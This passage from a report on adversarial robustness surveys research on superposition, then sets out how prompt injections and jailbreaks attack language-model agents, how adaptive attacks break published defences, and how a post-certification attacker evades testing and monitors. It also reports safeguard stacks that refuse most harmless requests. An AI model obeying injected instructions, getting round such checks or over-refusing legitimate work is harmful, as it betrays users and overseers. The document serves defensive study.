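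The high figure partly follows from the design. With two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten scores, so any change that raises one score also moves the others in a pattern fixed by the weights. The low figure matters more for ordinary networks. Attacks on the ten-dimensional version still succeeded, but overlap between the class directions explained little of their structure.

A network can also become compressed without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with increasing weight decay, a routine setting that keeps weights small. The final layer had 384 dimensions, but the number needed to describe 95 percent of the variation in its activations fell from 29 to 6, while the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

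### Robust networks with more features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a measure that does not require knowing the true features. They apply a sparse autoencoder to a layer and calculate each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is then

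F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value that the researchers could calculate from the weights.

Adversarial training reduced the number of features in some cases and increased it in others. The number as much as doubled with two classes but fell by up to 60 percent with ten. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the late layers rose up to fourfold. The late increase disappeared when the researchers reduced the network to a quarter of its width. They suggest that a network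 with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some.

This result does not necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's, because their ResNet18 networks classified ImageNet, a harder task on which Bereska and colleagues' account would predict a loss of features. The two studies also used different measures. Gorton and Lewis measured the error left by a fixed number of autoencoder entries, while Bereska and colleagues measured how evenly activation spreads across all the entries. Bereska and colleagues warn that their feature count depends on the autoencoder's settings, so it is better for comparing networks than for counting the features in one.

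Even with these reservations, the late layers of ResNet-18 are a problem for the simplest version of the theory. If a network can become more robust while the number of features per neuron rises, the amount of superposition alone does not determine its robustness. Many attacks could still work through interference if adversarial training moves the features into a safer arrangement.

### Which features disappear

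Where adversarial training does reduce superposition, the network may be discarding its non-robust features. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using Gorton and Lewis's toy network. Of the 100 features, Elimadi made 30 strong by multiplying their values by 6 and 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the standard network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

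The match is perfect, but the data made it likely. In the sparsest data, a typical input contains about three strong features and has an L2 length of about 10, so an attack budget of 10 percent is about 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase it or create it from nothing. Losing a weak feature also adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. The experiment shows that adversarial training can make a network drop features it would otherwise keep, but not that the features real networks drop are the ones Ilyas and colleagues described, which are useful for predicting a label. The toy network has no labels to predict, and Elimadi calls the division into strong and weak features an approximation.

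### Fewer features but not always a smaller circuit

Fewer features might also make a network's computation easier to trace. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. Elimadi trained two copies further on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), one with standard training and the other with adversarial training but otherwise identical. The attacks changed the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which a user typing text cannot do directly. After training, these attacks raised the loss by 1.64 on the standard copy and 0.36 on the adversarially trained one.

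The main test was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the right answer is "Anna". Both copies got more than 99 percent of these right. At the relevant positions in the sentences, a sparse autoencoder found 1,612 active features in the standard copy and 1,196 in the robust one, 26 percent fewer.

Elimadi then looked for each copy's circuit, the set of internal connections that produces the behaviour. The method ranks all 32,491 connections by estimated importance and keeps the top k. It replaces the signals on the rest with those from a sentence in which the names are swapped. The score Y is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and the circuit's faithfulness is

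(Y with the circuit − Y with everything swapped) / (Y of the intact model − Y with everything swapped)

For example, if the intact model scores 4, the fully swapped version −4 and the circuit 2.8, faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 85 percent. The table shows the smallest number of connections, among the sizes Elimadi tried, that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Standard copy | Robust copy |
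|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy's circuit was about eight times smaller at 95 percent faithfulness but no smaller at 85 percent, a pattern that could not have been predicted from its feature count, which was about a quarter lower. The circuit sizes tested were far apart, so circuits that tied may still differ moderately in size. The advantage at high faithfulness also appeared in the other robust versions that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair trained on different text.

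For someone auditing a model, the results at 90 and 95 percent are encouraging, because explaining nearly all of the behaviour took far fewer connections in the robust copy. But the results come from one small model and one task on which the two copies performed equally well. On a second task, comparing years, the robust copy performed worse, so a smaller circuit there could simply reflect weaker ability.

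### Diagnosis without a guarantee

Developers can read the overlaps between class directions directly from a classifier's final weights. Stevinson and colleagues' results suggest checking these overlaps after adding a narrow layer or increasing weight decay. If two networks have similar overlaps, the theory predicts that attacks will transfer well between them, which developers can test by running the attacks.

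Internal features could help detect some attacks. In the last stage of ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis found an average of 126 active autoencoder entries for unaltered images, 351 for images altered by PGD, and 128 for images altered by FGSM. A detector that flagged unusually high counts would catch many of the PGD images but miss most of the FGSM ones. An attacker who knew about the detector could also add a penalty for active entries to the PGD objective, as earlier adaptive attacks did against other detectors.

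None of this certifies that a network is robust. A sparse autoencoder describes activations only on the inputs its users examine, and its reconstruction of those is approximate, so an attack can work through the part it leaves out. Removing a known source of interference may not be enough either. Stevinson and colleagues point out that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, so fixing one weakness may only lead the attacker to use another.

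## Designing systems that tolerate a model's failure

No defence described so far makes a network right on every input. The best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack, and proofs of robustness cover only small changes to the input. Anyone building a system around such a network therefore has to limit the harm a wrong answer can do.

If an attacker can keep trying, limiting the damage a model's errors can do is better protection than making the errors rarer. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 29 attempts is 95 percent. Cutting the chance per attempt to 1 percent raises the number of attempts needed to 299, which a program may be able to submit in minutes. But if the model decides on refunds and ordinary software caps the total at $500 a day, no attack on the model can cost the company more than that in refunds.

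### Language models and agents

Designing systems to tolerate a model's failure matters most for language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Injections are especially dangerous in agents, which can send messages, make payments or run programs.

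Research on image classifiers had a clear goal, which was to prevent misclassification under a stated perturbation budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on language models has no equivalent. Image researchers had to limit the size of the change, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. With language models, a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so attackers may write anything. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the output, but that model can be wrong, can be attacked, and may make the same mistakes as the defence it is judging.

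A certificate for a language model requires a defined set of permitted changes. Attacks on language models are also harder to automate than attacks on image classifiers, because text consists of separate symbols and gradients are a poor guide to which symbol to change. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier.

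*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the majority of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and picked the attack most likely to work on each defence, so their results show that the defences can be broken, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

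Harm from an agent can be easier for a designer to prevent than harm from a chatbot, because an unauthorised payment is a matter of fact and ordinary software can often block it, while people may disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they look for designs that make agents safe by limiting what they can do.

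### Threat models and permissions

A threat model for an agent lists who might attack it, which inputs they control, and which actions they must not be able to cause. Writing one can expose attack routes that a designer would otherwise miss. One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues covers an assistant that finds and moves files on a computer. The attacker controls the names of some files as well as their contents, so even an assistant that never opened a file could read a hostile instruction.

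The document should also state what the designer assumes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), like several earlier designs, treats the user, the planning model, and the software behind each tool as trustworthy. A guarantee based on these assumptions doesn't cover a user who copies text from an attacker's website into a request.

The next step is to remove every permission that the task does not need. In the strictest version, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action selector, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. For example, a customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. An attacker can make the model choose the wrong action but cannot add a new one, so the worst outcome is the most harmful action on the list.

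A looser version lets the agent choose the tools for each task before it reads any outside material, and software then disables the rest. This helps little when the task requires a dangerous tool. For example, an email assistant has to be able to send email.

Restricting permissions limits the damage an attacker can do by fooling an image classifier. If face recognition opens the front door of an office but not the safe, an intruder whose disguise fools it can enter the office but still needs another way to open the safe.

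### Separating untrusted data from decisions

Designers can keep an agent from following strangers' instructions even when it needs a dangerous tool. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant can commit to a plan of reading today's entries and then sending one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry then can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email, because that text comes from the calendar.

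A stronger design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. To send a message to an address that appears somewhere in a document, they would work as follows:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the address.
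2. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name, such as A, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model gives the instruction to send the message to A.
4. The software replaces A with the stored address and sends the message.

An instruction hidden in the document never reaches the model that can act on it, but the document could still supply the attacker's address. Later systems guard against this with information-flow control, in which software labels every piece of data. In CaMeL, a leading example that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2025, a privileged model writes a complete program for the task, and the program then runs on the untrusted data.

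*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes the usual rules. Data are trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. One policy allows an action only if it was decided on in a trusted context. Another allows data to leave the system only if every recipient has permission to read them. In the example, the second policy would stop a confidential message from going to the attacker's address, even though the address came from the document the user named.

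Such systems have done well in tests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a programming language for agents that tracks these labels automatically. On simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. *APPA* (2026), another system based on information-flow control, had no successful attacks in 1,320 runs while scoring 64.2 to 91 percent on its measure of usefulness. If those runs were a random sample of future attacks, the true rate of successful attacks on APPA would probably be below about 0.23 percent, but this limit does not apply to an attacker who studies the system and designs an attack for it.

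A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Trident* (2026) passes every action through a monitor made of ordinary software, and its computer-checked security proofs do not assume that any language model behaves correctly. The system also measures how much information from untrusted data reaches its planning model. For example, if only three yes-or-no answers from a hostile document reach the model and everything else stays fixed, the attacker can steer it into at most 2³ = 8 courses of action. If no answers reach the model, the attacker cannot change its course of action.

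These guarantees have gaps. *SPA* (2026) points out that fixing an agent's plan does not control where information goes, and that agents increasingly store results and reuse them later. A hostile document may therefore corrupt a later task even if it has no immediate effect. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, designers also easily make mistakes where labelled data enter or leave the system, and their deliberate exceptions are hard to audit.

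Strict labelling can also stop useful work. Once an agent reads an untrusted page, everything it derives from that page is untrusted, and the policies may block every later action. *APPA* therefore lets the agent inspect such material in a separate, confined process so that the main task can continue.

In some tasks, untrusted data has to influence the system's decisions. If a user asks an agent to work through the to-do list in a shared document, the document has to determine what the agent does. *Trident* includes 45 test tasks that require the agent to read untrusted data, ranging from requests that fully specify the agent's actions to requests that leave them entirely dependent on the data. A self-driving car is at the far end of this range, because its braking has to depend on the camera images.

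### Layers that fail together

Where untrusted data must influence an action, a designer can add a second check. The benefit depends on whether the two checks miss the same attacks. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two checks misses 10 percent of attacks. If the misses are independent, their correlation ρ is 0, and only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 5.5 percent. The second check then stops only 45 percent of the attacks that the first one missed, compared with 90 percent when the misses are independent and none when ρ is 1.

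Developers of language models often stack several safeguards in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Two were statistical filters on the prompt's text, and two were probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. The others were a separate guard model trained to recognise harmful content, an added instruction encouraging refusals, and a vote over several randomly altered copies of the prompt.

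They attacked the system with 100 harmful requests and repeated the experiment three times. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74 percent of the time. The guard model alone cut this to 3 percent and the vote cut it to 65 percent, while the other five safeguards made no clear difference. But a different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against the guard model 19 percent of the time.

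A developer might predict how well a combination of safeguards would work by attacking each one separately and counting the requests for which every attack succeeded. The table compares this prediction with the result of attacking the whole combination. All figures are attack success rates.

| Safeguards | Predicted | Best single safeguard | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
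| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| One probe and the added instruction | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| One text filter and the vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |

In every combination without the guard model, the prediction was 7 to 10 percentage points too optimistic. None of the four pairs of safeguards outperformed its stronger member. Six safeguards together outperformed the best single one, but by less than half the predicted margin.

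The safeguards miss the same attacks partly because some harmful requests are easier to get past the model than others, whatever surrounds it, and not only because of a shared design flaw. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that figure. Four of the seven safeguards also blocked at most 30 of 800 attack prompts, and two safeguards that block so few will naturally miss mostly the same attacks.

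The layers also rejected legitimate users. On 100 harmless requests, the unprotected model refused 8 percent and the full set of safeguards refused 83 percent. Adding up the separate refusals predicted 60 percent, but the safeguards interfered with one another and caused refusals that none produced alone. The full system also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a second set. Both sets contain requests that can look suspicious, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Larger models may also behave differently. The experiment still shows why developers should test the whole system instead of calculating its performance from tests of the parts.

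For physical systems, a useful second check relies on information that the attacker cannot alter in the same way. The same stickers on a stop sign may fool two image classifiers. A map of stop sign locations is a more independent check, because the stickers do not change the map. But the map will miss a temporary sign at a building site, so a self-driving car needs a rule for when the camera and the map disagree. If the car stops whenever either one shows a sign, hiding a sign becomes harder, but a fake sign can still stop the car.

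### Abstention and human review

A system can also abstain when its model's confidence is low. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 ordinary images, and 35 of those errors are on the 100 images where its confidence is lowest. If it abstains on those 100, it makes 15 errors on the remaining 900, which lowers its error rate from 5 to 1.7 percent. Abstaining helps with naturally difficult images but not with many adversarial examples, which the model may misclassify with 99 percent confidence.

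A certificate gives the system a better reason to answer, because it guarantees that every image within a certain distance of the input gets the same label. If that distance covers the full perturbation budget, the unaltered original gets that label too, so an attacker who stayed within the budget cannot have changed the answer. The system can abstain on images without such a certificate, but with today's certified models, it would reject many ordinary ones.

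The system also needs a safe fallback for when the model abstains. A photo album can leave a picture unlabelled, and a payment system can hold a transfer until the next day, but a car on a motorway cannot simply stop. An attacker may want the system to abstain, for example to delay a competitor's payments, so the designer has to treat repeated abstention as a possible attack.

The usual fallback is human review, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and *APPA* also lists approval fatigue among the drawbacks of mandatory review. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes over eight hours. If only 20 of those actions could do serious harm, the reviewer could spend 25 minutes on each of them in the same time. Restricting permissions therefore makes human review more effective, because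 it leaves fewer dangerous actions to examine.

The information shown to reviewers matters as much as the time they have. A summary written by the agent may repeat what an attacker wants the reviewer to believe, so the approval screen should take the recipient, the amount and any attached files directly from the action that the software is about to carry out. An approval should also cover only that action. *Trident* follows this rule and uses fixed conditions for when to ask the user, so text in a hostile document cannot stop the system from asking.

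Even a careful reviewer is not fully independent of the model. A false invoice that fooled the agent may fool a person too.

### What testing can and cannot assure

As with image defences, people testing an agent have to design new attacks instead of relying on known ones. They should test the complete system, including its filters, permissions and review process. They should also use several kinds of attack, because a good average result can hide a serious weakness. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across different kinds of change to an image.

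Measuring a failure rate precisely takes many trials, even without an attacker. Singh (2026) calculates in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that one standard form of test would need about 23,000 trials to distinguish a 45 percent failure rate from a 46 percent one.

No number of trials can detect an attacker who waits until testing is over, even when the model itself isn't deceptive. Suppose the attacker controls some of the text an agent reads, keeps it harmless during testing, and starts the attack once the system is certified. The agent behaves during the tests exactly as it would without an attacker, so the results contain no trace of the attack.

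Singh proves a lower limit on the damage such an attacker can do. If the certificate permits H further tasks without inspection, the expected number of additional violations is at least

H × (v − p) × c

where v is the violation rate under attack, p is the rate without an attack, and c is the probability that an unattacked system passes the test. With H = 1,000, v = 50 percent, p = 1 percent and c = 95 percent, the attacker can cause about 466 additional violations. A different statistical test does not reduce this number unless it also fails more unattacked systems. The designer can reduce it by making certificates expire sooner, which lowers H, or by restricting the agent's permissions, which can lower v.

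The result assumes that the attacker can tell when testing has ended and still has access afterwards. In an experiment with simulated banking tasks, an attack that began after certification caused 96 violations in 192 tasks, compared with none in the 191 completed tasks without an attack.

With continued monitoring, an attacker can't assume that nobody is watching. Singh tested a monitor that kept a running score of violations and permanently stopped the agent once the evidence against it was strong enough. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Over 24 planned tasks, the average number of violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81, and the monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

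Much of this improvement came from stopping work, as the agent completed an average of 12.21 tasks instead of 24. The violation rate per completed task therefore fell less sharply, from 50 to about 31 percent. The monitor also has to detect violations reliably and soon enough to act. It can limit a series of small thefts, but it cannot undo a single transfer that empties an account.

A certificate also applies only to the version of the model that the testers examined. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their language models without announcing it, which makes earlier results hard to reproduce. An organisation that relies on such a model should repeat its tests after each update and keep records that let it trace a failure to a particular version.

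### Weighing the costs

Safeguards can make a system less accurate, slower or less useful. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and human review delays every action it covers. Information-flow control can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. The agent built in the paper's new language was about as useful as CaMeL without those checks, even though its own protection was always on, so a large part of the loss came from CaMeL's particular design.

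Whether security controls are worth their cost depends on what an attack could do. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks a month and each saves its owner $1. Controls that halve the number of completed tasks cost the owner $5,000 a month, so they are worth having if they prevent more than that in expected losses. They could easily do so for an agent with access to a company's bank account, but almost certainly not for one that sorts recipes.

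Sensible first steps are restrictions that rarely or never interfere with legitimate use, such as removing a tool the agent never needs or setting a daily limit well above normal spending. Extra safeguards deserve more suspicion, because some reject many legitimate requests while adding almost no protection. With the added instruction, for example, Vicuna-7B refused 39 percent of the 100 harmless requests instead of 8 percent, but attacks succeeded about as often as before.

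### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, names the kinds of attack and the known ways to reduce them. Vassilev and colleagues intend this common vocabulary to inform later standards and practice guides. NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary guidance for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, and it sets no required level of robustness. A designer can use it as a checklist when writing a threat model. NIST's separate Risk Management Framework calls for monitoring after release, with plans for responding to incidents and taking a system out of service.

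The EU AI Act imposes legal duties, but in general terms. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Their makers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples and data poisoning. Makers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so under the law a system can be robust even if one of its components is not.

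Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget, test or minimum robust accuracy. It requires makers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack. It also does not define redundancy, so two backups that fail on the same inputs might appear to satisfy the text. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions and discuss how to connect the legal terms with those used in machine-learning research.

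The requirements do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

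Technical standards are supposed to make the law's general duties specific, and a system that meets the standards will count as complying. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Until a standard on robustness appears, makers have to decide for themselves which attackers to consider and how much protection is appropriate.
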